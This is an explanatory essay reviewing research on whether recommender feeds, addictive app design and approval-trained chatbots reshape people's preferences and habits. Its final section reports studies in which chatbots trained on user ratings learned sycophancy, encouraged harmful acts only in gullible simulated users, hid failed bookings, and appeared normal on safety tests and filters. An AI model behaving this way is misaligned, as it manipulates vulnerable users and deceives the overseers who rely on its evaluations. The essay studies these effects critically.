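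This is called choice blindness. A feed that treats Ruth as a politics enthusiast might likewise supply her with a taste that she then finds reasons for. The clipboard experiment falls well short of showing this. Hall and colleagues explained the trick to all the participants at the end and did not measure whether any of the new opinions lasted, though they speculate that some might have. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments have come to prefer the option swapped in for their own choice, but the measurements they describe came seconds later. A recommender also works from what Ruth actually clicked on, whereas Hall and colleagues gave people a false account of their own answers.

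### Ratings pulled towards the forecast

Laboratory experiments on recommenders have found a clear effect on one narrow measure, the ratings people give. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether showing people a predicted rating, such as "you would rate this 4.5 out of 5", pulls their own ratings towards it.

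In the first of three studies, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Some saw an invented forecast of 1.5 stars from a recommender, and others saw one of 4.5. Among those who saw the forecast before watching, the low group gave the episode 2.78 stars on average and the high group 3.48. People who saw no forecast gave it 3.22. Overall, ratings in the high and low groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. This difference mostly vanished when the experimenters described the recommender as an early test version.

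The second study replaced the invented number with a working recommender's forecast, which the experimenters raised or lowered by 1.5 stars for some of the 197 participants. Ratings in the high and low groups differed by about half a star, or 0.53 standard deviations. People who saw the unaltered forecast gave almost the same ratings as people who saw no forecast. In the third study, 61 people rated jokes after the experimenters showed them forecasts shifted by various amounts. On average, each star of shift moved ratings by 0.35 of a star.

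That slope means that a prediction can partly make itself come true. Suppose a recommender overestimates by one star how much Ruth will like a film. If accidental errors shift ratings as much as the experimenters' deliberate ones, her rating rises by 0.35 stars and the measured error falls to 0.65. The system appears about a third more accurate, even though it has gained no information about her taste. Adomavicius and colleagues list this among their concerns, along with contaminated data for later training.

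It is less clear that anybody's preferences changed. The journal version of this work, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the displayed rating as an anchor for the preference that a viewer constructs. But in the first study, it made no difference whether people saw the rating before or after the episode. A rating shown afterward cannot change the experience of watching, so it probably affects how people translate a vague liking into stars. In later experiments, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, displayed recommendations also swayed how much people were willing to pay. That matters commercially, but the recommendation may affect the price people state in the same way it affects their star ratings, without changing their preferences.

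### What happens on real platforms

The best evidence that personalisation narrows behaviour comes from Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 850,000 subscribers in 17 countries to receive either podcast recommendations based on their own music listening or podcasts popular with people of their age and sex. Personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by 29 per cent and reduced the variety in an average person's listening by 11.5 per cent. Variety across the whole population rose by 6 per cent because individuals narrowed in different directions, whereas Chaney and colleagues' simulated users had converged. The effect also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment didn't change. This could mean that users' preferences had changed, but a listener who has found a podcast she likes will also return to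 it from elsewhere in the app.

*Assessing Preference Manipulation in Amazon's Recommender System* comes closer to addressing preferences, but its design is weaker. It applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard it is for a user to change preferences, to Amazon book data from 1998 to 2018. The measure grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the period. The study takes this as evidence that the recommender made changing preferences harder, but it had no comparison group, and Amazon's catalogue and customers changed a great deal in those twenty years. *Ensuring Ethical AI*, a HackerNoon repost of part of the study, reports that the way the measure is calculated also skews the sample of more than 50,000 users, so the finding may not hold for customers in general.

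On YouTube, the two most careful recent studies found weaker effects from recommendations than the popular account predicts. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then followed YouTube's recommendations, while others kept copying the user. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than those that copied users' own choices, especially when the user watched a lot of partisan content. Bots have no preferences that could change, so the study can only measure what the system shows.

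Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, used real videos, and made its recommendations either politically balanced or slanted (*Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*). Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations affected what people chose to watch but had no consistent detectable effect on their policy views. Because the exposure was short, the experiments could not detect changes that take months.

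An experiment on X had different results. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions. The share who prioritised issues that Republicans emphasise rose by about five percentage points. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off, which probably explains why switching the other way had no comparable effect.

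This is the strongest evidence so far that a deployed feed can have a lasting effect on users. But it fits Russell's account poorly, because neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility between the parties, so users moved in one direction without moving towards the extremes. The shift may also consist partly of new information, or misinformation, about matters such as the war in Ukraine. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months and found no significant effect on political attitudes. The X result offers one explanation, which is that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects.

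For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down their feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. After ten days, warmth towards the other party had fallen by about two points on a 100-point scale among users shown more of these posts, and risen by about as much among those shown fewer. This shows that a ranking designed by experimenters can influence how users feel about the other party, but not whether training X's own system would produce a ranking that uses this effect.

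| Study | People | Comparison | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | 206, 197 and 61 | High or low displayed forecast | Ratings moved 0.35 stars per star of shift (third study) | Stated preference, immediately |
| Holtz and colleagues | About 850,000 | Personalised or popular podcasts | Streams +29%; individual variety −11.5% | Behaviour |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Bots copying real users | Following recommendations or the person | Less partisan viewing with recommendations | Exposure |
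| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | Balanced or slanted recommendations | Viewing changed; no consistent effect on policy views | Behaviour and stated attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 | Algorithmic or chronological feed, seven weeks | Conservative shift when switched on; none when switched off | Exposure, behaviour and stated attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | More or fewer hostile posts, ten days | About two points of warmth out of 100 | Stated attitudes |

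Several of these studies found that feeds change users' behavior, and two found that feeds change their stated opinions. The definition of a preference shift requires holding both options and information fixed, which none of these studies did. None tested whether users had become easier to predict.

### Would changing people be worth it?

Zach Freitas-Groff, the economist who posts as zdgroff, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would in principle change its users, but he doubts that present systems do so for the reason Russell gives. He argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gains from showing people what they already like.

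Noise is the weaker part of the objection. Suppose two weeks of steering raises people's chance of clicking on a later item from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Nobody could see that in one person's history. If each person had one chance to click, an analyst would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Most academics couldn't get a sample that large, but a platform with tens of millions of daily users easily could. It would still be hard to work out which of thousands of recommendations caused the change.

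The point about matching is stronger, and the experiments support it. Personalisation raised podcast streams on Spotify by 29 per cent. The long-horizon methods that Pinterest and Kuaishou tested mostly moved total use by a fraction of one per cent, and even that may not have come from changing anyone. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of matching, because Spotify's control group had no personal recommendations, while Pinterest and Kuaishou started from systems that already matched people well. Still, if reshaping viewers produced large gains, systems rewarded for later behaviour would probably have found more of them. This lowers the likely size of the effect but doesn't rule it out, because a small gain can matter to a company that has exhausted the large ones.

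In the forum replies, a commenter called nora says Russell's claim depends on people being malleable in the right way and algorithms being strong enough to detect it. She thinks both conditions probably hold. Another commenter, Flodorner, points to an experiment in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. The choice of method suggests at least some planning. Flodorner became more worried after reading about the experiment, but concedes that a short-sighted method might have done just as well.

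Ozzie Gooen replies that plenty of people tell stories of relatives whom a television news channel transformed, and that if channels can do that, a recommender that leads people to them will do it too. Freitas-Groff answers that these changes take prolonged exposure. A recommender would have to suggest the same sort of video again and again, and the clicks it got directly from those videos would far outweigh anything it gained from the changed person afterwards.

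Freitas-Groff is probably right about that. But if the direct clicks are reason enough to keep suggesting the videos, a short-sighted system will produce the prolonged exposure by itself, as in the simpler explanation that the commenter reallyeli offered. Freitas-Groff's objection therefore counts against the third step of Russell's argument, the learning, but not against the second, the influence.

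### An experiment that could decide it

The experiment that Freitas-Groff proposed would measure the disputed quantity directly. With some additions to deal with the problems described so far, it would go like this:

1. Offer a large group of people a series of menus, each with the same items and the same short descriptions, and record what they choose.
2. Randomly give half of them a personalised feed for several months and the other half a feed that ignores their behaviour.
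3. Turn both feeds off and offer everybody a new series of menus. The recommender has no say in what appears on them or in what order.
4. Train the same forecasting method separately on each group, using some of the new choices, and test it on the rest. Compare how often it is right.

In the fourth step, the forecaster must work from the same number of menu choices for each person and have no access to the feed's records. Otherwise, it could better forecast the choices of people who used the personalised feed even if they had not changed, because the company knows more about them. It also helps to report both what people chose and how predictable they were, because predictable users don't always click more.

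To detect a rise in forecasting accuracy from 50 to 51 per cent, such a test would need about 39,000 choices in each group. If each person made 40 choices, that would require around 1,000 people per group, or rather more in practice, because one person's choices resemble one another. The X experiment recruited enough people for that.

Freitas-Groff admits that differences in what the two groups know remain the weak point. Researchers could show both groups a trailer for every item before they choose. That would remove the simplest differences, but not the effect of having watched forty videos about fermentation.

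A positive result would also leave reallyeli unconvinced. It would show that feeds make people more predictable, but this might be a by-product of maximising immediate clicks. To test whether algorithms learn to exploit the effect, reallyeli suggests giving one some content that gets many clicks and some that gets fewer but makes those who click on it more polarised. An algorithm that learned to give up clicks to show the second kind would be doing what Russell describes. Researchers could combine the two ideas by adding a third group to the main experiment, with a feed trained only on the next click, and checking whether the long-horizon feed made people more predictable than the next-click feed did.

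None of the experiments in the table followed this design. Gauthier and colleagues came closest, because they randomised a real feed and tracked what persisted after it was switched off. However, they compared opinions and follows, not how well anyone could forecast a choice from a common menu. Freitas-Groff thought the test might find nothing, and said a null result would be interesting only if the researchers had one of the algorithms Russell was talking about and data on the scale such an algorithm normally has. Outside researchers can randomise people's feeds with a browser extension or a cash payment, but they need a platform's cooperation to change what its algorithm trains on.

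## Features that build habits and target weaknesses

An experiment that turns off the feeds and gives everybody the same menu would detect a change in Ruth's tastes, but not her new habit of opening the app every night at eleven, because nothing in the test prompts her to open it. The habit makes her more predictable even if she likes the same videos as before. The interface (the screens, buttons and alerts around the videos) can build such a habit without the recommender.

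### Cue, act and reward

Psychologists commonly define a habit as repeated behaviour that a cue sets off automatically. The cue can be a place, a notification, boredom or the app a person has just used (Peters, Chi and colleagues, *Social Media Use is Predictable from App Sequences*, 2024). People first act for a reward, but with repetition the cue alone comes to trigger the act, which can continue even after the reward has gone. If Ruth always opens a video app when she gets into bed, she may eventually do so whether or not last night's videos were any good. Research described in Oregon State University's *Resolving to spend less time on your smartphone?* (2025) found that phone habits are stronger in places people go to automatically, such as the bus they take to work.

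A notification is an external cue to open an app. When Ruth's phone buzzes, she opens the app and finds a reply to her comment. The company can record which alerts brought her back and at what time, and use this to predict when she will respond to the next one. After enough repetitions, she may start checking the app without a notification.

Infinite scroll loads new posts whenever a user nears the end of the old ones. On a page that ends, the user stops at the bottom unless she does something to see more. With infinite scroll, the next post is already half visible, and a flick of the thumb shows the rest. Each extra screen also gives the company somewhere to put an advertisement.

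Autoplay starts the next video by itself, so viewers have to act to stop it. The company can count on another video starting and can sell an advertisement before it. However, viewing time becomes a worse guide to viewers' preferences, since they may have fallen asleep.

The reward works best for the company if Ruth can't tell when it will come. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026), an article on European regulation, compares this uncertainty to a slot machine and argues that it makes people more likely to continue. Suppose exactly every fifth video were good. After a good one, Ruth would know that four dull ones were coming and could sensibly put the phone down. If each video instead has a one in five chance of being good, the next one is always as promising as the last, so no moment is a better time to stop than any other.

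### How the feed and the interface combine

Isola treats addictive design as a property of the whole service. The recommender selects the posts each user is most likely to find rewarding, while infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where they might leave.

Some invented numbers show how much the combination can matter. Suppose that Ruth only ever stops after a dull video. If she has to choose the next video herself, she stops after half of the dull ones. If the next one starts automatically, she stops after a fifth of them. The average number of videos she watches in a session is then:

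| | Half the videos are dull | A quarter are dull |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses the next video | 4 | 8 |
| The next video starts automatically | 10 | 20 |

Better recommendations double the length of Ruth's session, and autoplay makes it two and a half times as long. Together they make it five times as long, because the two effects multiply. Her session gets longer without any change in her tastes, since she finds the same videos dull throughout.

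### How regular people are

Peters and colleagues used two weeks of phone records from 99 American adults to test how well a model could forecast social media use. From the sequence of the last 20 apps a person had opened, the model estimated how likely the next was to be a social media app. When a moment just before someone opened a social media app was compared with a moment just before someone opened another app, the model gave the first a higher estimate 78 per cent of the time. When both moments came from the same person, the figure averaged about 70 per cent, and ranged across people from barely better than guessing to 91 per cent.

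People's predictability had little to do with how often they used social media. Someone who opens Instagram twice a day, always after checking her email, can be easier to predict than someone who opens it forty times at random. But a regular sequence isn't necessarily a habit in the psychological sense. For example, someone may open Instagram after her messages because a friend keeps sending her links. Peters and colleagues excluded people who made little use of their phones or social media, so the results describe fairly heavy users.

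*Quantifying digital habits* (2025) compared 6,816 people's questionnaire answers about their habits with six weeks of tracking across six platforms. People's ratings of how habitually they used the platforms correlated only weakly with their actual use (0.28 to 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Simple counts of past sessions and hours predicted future use at least 64 per cent better than the ratings did. A company with usage logs can therefore predict a person's use better from those logs than by asking about their habits.

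Both studies show that use is regular. To show that apps made people more regular, researchers would need to compare their users with people whose apps lacked these features.

### How much of the use is unwanted

A person may be happy to have a regular habit. The best-known attempt to measure unwanted use is an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran in 2020 and reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), which was published in a journal in 2022. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. This meaning of "habit" is broader than the psychologists' because Ruth's demand could grow either because she responds automatically to a cue or because she has come to like the videos more.

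They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app on their Android phones to record screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. (Allcott and colleagues call all of this social media, which is a stretch for the browsers.)

To test for habit formation, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39 per cent. Cutting back made it easier to keep using the apps less after the payments stopped, and the group's daily use was still 19 minutes lower than the control group's over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

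Participants knew about the payments three weeks ahead. Someone who took their own habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the later reduction easier. Participants barely did so, although they seem to have understood the habit, since they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended.

To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, without paying them to use it. The limits took effect the next day and in most cases could not be overridden immediately. Even so, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks, which people content with their use would have no reason to do. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

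From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, and the rest comes from a model of how the habit weakens over time. If Ruth watches less this month, she will want to watch less next month too, and the model adds up these later reductions. It assumes that the habit fades at a constant rate, that demand responds linearly to its causes, and that the limits completely removed the self-control problem. If they removed only part of it, the true figure would be higher.

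*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that returns to the same data, emphasises how much people differed. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The brief also lists reasons for caution. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Short-video feeds have since become far more common, so the share today could be quite different.

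The experiment varied payments and time limits but didn't change the apps, so its results don't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to autoplay or infinite scroll and how many would remain with any portable entertainment.

### Aiming at a weak moment

A company can make money if a user, Ruth, does things at midnight that she would have ruled out at noon. It could infer a lasting trait, such as impulsiveness, and word an offer to suit it. It could also infer a passing mood from the hour and how she is scrolling, and time the offer to match. If its inputs include the time of day, a model trained on purchases can predict when Ruth will give in without labelling her tired or lonely.

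*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the most widely discussed field test of targeting by personality trait. In the first of three studies, the researchers ran Facebook advertisements for a British beauty retailer for a week, some designed for extraverts and others for introverts. Facebook let advertisers select people by "Likes", the pages and topics users had endorsed, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database that linked millions of people's Likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. Women who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* were placed in the introverted audience, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" in the extraverted one. Each audience received both kinds of advertisement.

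The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy (95% interval 1.25 to 1.90). About 15 in every 100,000 bought something when the advertisement matched, compared with about 10 when it didn't. Matching made no difference to clicks, so a system would have had to be trained on purchases to learn from this campaign.

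The main criticism is that Facebook, not the researchers, decided which women within each audience saw which advertisement. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that advertising platforms choose who sees an advertisement partly based on its content, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the advertisement from that of the algorithm's choice of viewers. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a later study using Meta's advertising system, also found signs that it had not distributed advertisements at random.

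The design offers some protection, because a better advertisement or a higher-spending audience would not by itself give matched pairs an advantage. But the algorithm may have been better at finding likely buyers when the advertisement matched the audience, in which case the advantage would partly reflect who saw the advertisements.

Later work on political advertising avoids this problem because the researchers chose what participants saw. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used British political advertisements from Facebook, matched to people's openness to new experiences. A pop-up told some participants that an advertisement might be targeting them, but the matched advertisements were still more persuasive.

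The study by Matz and colleagues supports the claim that targeting ads with a crude guess at someone's personality, based on a single Like, may slightly increase sales. Matching a face cream to an extravert is quite different from exploiting a weakness, though. Matz and colleagues raise the possibility of showing casino advertisements to people with traits linked to pathological gambling, but they did not test it, and they did not time any offer to a person's mood. It is reasonable to worry that the same method works on people at their weakest, but the study leaves that question open.

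### Whether to call it addiction

The case for the word "addiction" rests on people's accounts of losing control and on the limits they set for themselves. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, more than half of participants felt they used their phones too much. Eighty-four per cent said they often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended, and 41 per cent reported at least one sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep. Shares this high may reflect the questionnaire as much as the participants, because a list of symptoms adapted from drug addiction can pick up a lot of ordinary behaviour.

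Patrick Grady (2026) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, opposes proposed European rules. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that nobody can diagnose it, and that the European Commission has no clinical evidence that the features in question cause it. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might also cover books and television.

Grady is right about the diagnosis. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction. The World Health Organization lists a disorder for digital gaming, so the absence of a drug doesn't rule out a diagnosis.

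In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of motivation found in drug addiction. One influential theory holds that addicts increasingly want a drug without liking it any better. Studies also commonly find that addicts keep pursuing a drug after it has become less rewarding. In two experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok. Gunschera and colleagues used these choices to estimate "wanting", a general readiness to make the effort regardless of how much is required or how large the reward is.

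In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked to watch TikTok in one session and Netflix in another. They wanted the two about equally. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, but only because they liked it less, whereas the theory predicts that they would want it more. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. Those who felt addicted showed no sign of wanting it more. Removing the colour and sound reduced their enjoyment more than the other group's, and they showed no sign of being more inclined to keep working for it despite enjoying it less.

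Gunschera and colleagues conclude that heavy social media use probably works differently from drug addiction. But across all participants in the second experiment, removing colour and sound greatly reduced how much people liked TikTok without changing the measure of wanting, which complicates this conclusion. The whole sample may have been acting out of habit, or the measure may miss changes in motivation, since it is supposed to be independent of how good the reward is. Netflix is also a demanding comparison because it has its own recommendations and autoplay. Gunschera and colleagues did not test how people react to cues or how well they can stop themselves, the processes that notifications and infinite scroll would be most likely to affect.

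They suggest that the usual questionnaires may be measuring distress and a sense of lost control, which can deserve help whatever their cause. This is compatible with Allcott and colleagues' results. Ruth can lose 48 minutes a day that she wanted to keep and still not have a disorder, and wanting them back is not evidence that she has one.

Grady's point about books and television needs a different answer, because engaging and addictive features both increase use. Allcott and colleagues propose telling them apart by asking what people would choose in advance. A novel that keeps Ruth up until one in the morning is engaging if she is glad to have the sequel waiting for the next night. If autoplay keeps her up just as late and she would turn it off for the next night, it is addictive in their sense, even though she will use it if it is on. They call for more research on this distinction, which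 could be done one feature at a time.

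## Chatbots that learn from approval and attachment

A chatbot writes each reply for the person who will read it, while a recommender can only choose among videos that other people have made. Training can adjust the chatbot's tone, its advice, what it leaves out and how it responds when the user wants to end the conversation. A chatbot scored on approval therefore has many more ways to raise its score than a recommender does.

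Studies of chatbots often don't clearly distinguish between changing a belief, changing a preference and forming an attachment. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. If the chatbot takes her side and she becomes more certain that she was right, her belief has changed. If she would now rather spend the evening with the chatbot than ring her sister, although she has the same choice as before and knows nothing new, her preference has changed. If she misses this particular chatbot when it is unavailable, and an equally capable one wouldn't do, she has formed an attachment.

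### From a thumbs-up to a different reply

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train it on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals, then updates the model to make high-rated replies more likely and low-rated ones less likely.

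The ratings used to come mainly from paid annotators. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta added the reactions of ordinary users to its own chatbot, Meta AI:

1. Users can press on a reply and leave a heart. They do so for about one reply in a thousand.
2. Engineers collect a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and train a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply will get one.
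3. The chatbot's model writes four replies to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and training moves the chatbot towards the best one.
4. The engineers repeat this over many prompts. They also reward helpfulness and safety, and penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started.

The third step can turn an occasional habit into a constant one. Suppose that one reply in ten flatters the user and that the reward model always scores flattery highest. In a set of four replies, at least one will flatter 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), so 34 per cent of the winning replies will be flattering. If the model matched the winners exactly each time, the share of flattering replies would rise from 10 per cent to 34, then 81, then 99.9. The penalty for drifting and the other rewards slow this down.

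A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking it to, because the reward model gives higher scores to replies that tend to get heart reactions from users. It will also give a false reply a higher score if users can't tell that it is false when they rate it.

A model trained on ratings of individual replies has no direct incentive to make a user depend on it, because the benefits of dependence come later. But companies also choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's live tests compare versions partly on usage patterns, which could favour one that people come to depend on. Similarly, in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, an outer loop that selected between models revealed incentives that had stayed hidden when training rewarded only immediate results. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their measure of approval partly because they correlated with retention. When the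 share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher.

### Simulated users who could be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and give thumbs up or down. After each round of ratings they updated the chatbot and collected new ratings on the updated version. The conversations fell into four kinds:

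| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
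| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot developed these behaviours within a few rounds, although it could find them only through random variation in its replies. The smoking conversations come closest to Russell's shortcut, because the advice changes what the user does, and that raises later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. Even in these conversations, leaving out the drawbacks works by changing what the user believes. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot gave users what they already wanted. The model learned to exploit ratings, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed.

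At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. This is implausible for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. The background notes implied that the gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

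A simplified case shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable and give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while everyone else gives one only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up 98 per cent of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets it 2 per cent of the time. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart, and gives each the response it approves of, gets a thumbs-up every time. If gameable users were rarer, the chatbot would gain less by exploiting them, but it would still gain something.

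### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the chatbot was almost as harmful in the therapy conversations as it was without them, but it did better on standard safety tests. A developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm score, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for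 example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that the filter missed.

Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, even in the most harmful models. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. A chatbot that misbehaves only with certain people will look normal on a test that doesn't include them. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before it replied did not help much either, because the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

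The simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real people, because a note at the start of the conversation gave their vulnerabilities. On the other hand, the chatbot learned all this from exchanges of one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They expect better methods for training over long conversations to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this.

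### Ratings from real people

Later work has confirmed parts of this in real users. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta AI on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on hearts in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent, from 0.1 to about 0.13 per cent of replies. The replies became more cheerful, and the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Scores for helpfulness fell by 4 per cent with the small weight and 16 per cent with the larger one, so the paper's introduction overstates the result when it says the 28 per cent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The statistics also treat every prompt as independent, although one person sends many prompts, so the smaller gain is less certain than it looks.

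The version with the larger weight also said goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The company wanted people to keep talking, but the chatbot learned to end conversations because its training rewarded hearts rather than time spent talking.

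Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation, not by how suggestible people were, so their test can't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation did.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

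Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. In its first post on the episode, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

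This account is credible partly because it embarrasses the company, but it does not come from an experiment. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes similar limits in the wider evidence. Several studies have found more sycophancy after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, but these findings are mostly observational, so it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

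User ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for those that might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

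A developer who trained on those ratings without correcting for this would reward the risky conversations. The ratings don't show that these conversations changed anyone, because the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues did find some cases of actual harm. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words were not their own, and they could have rated the conversation positively before they felt that regret.

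### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on people directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

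In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic chatbot and others used one adjusted not to be sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

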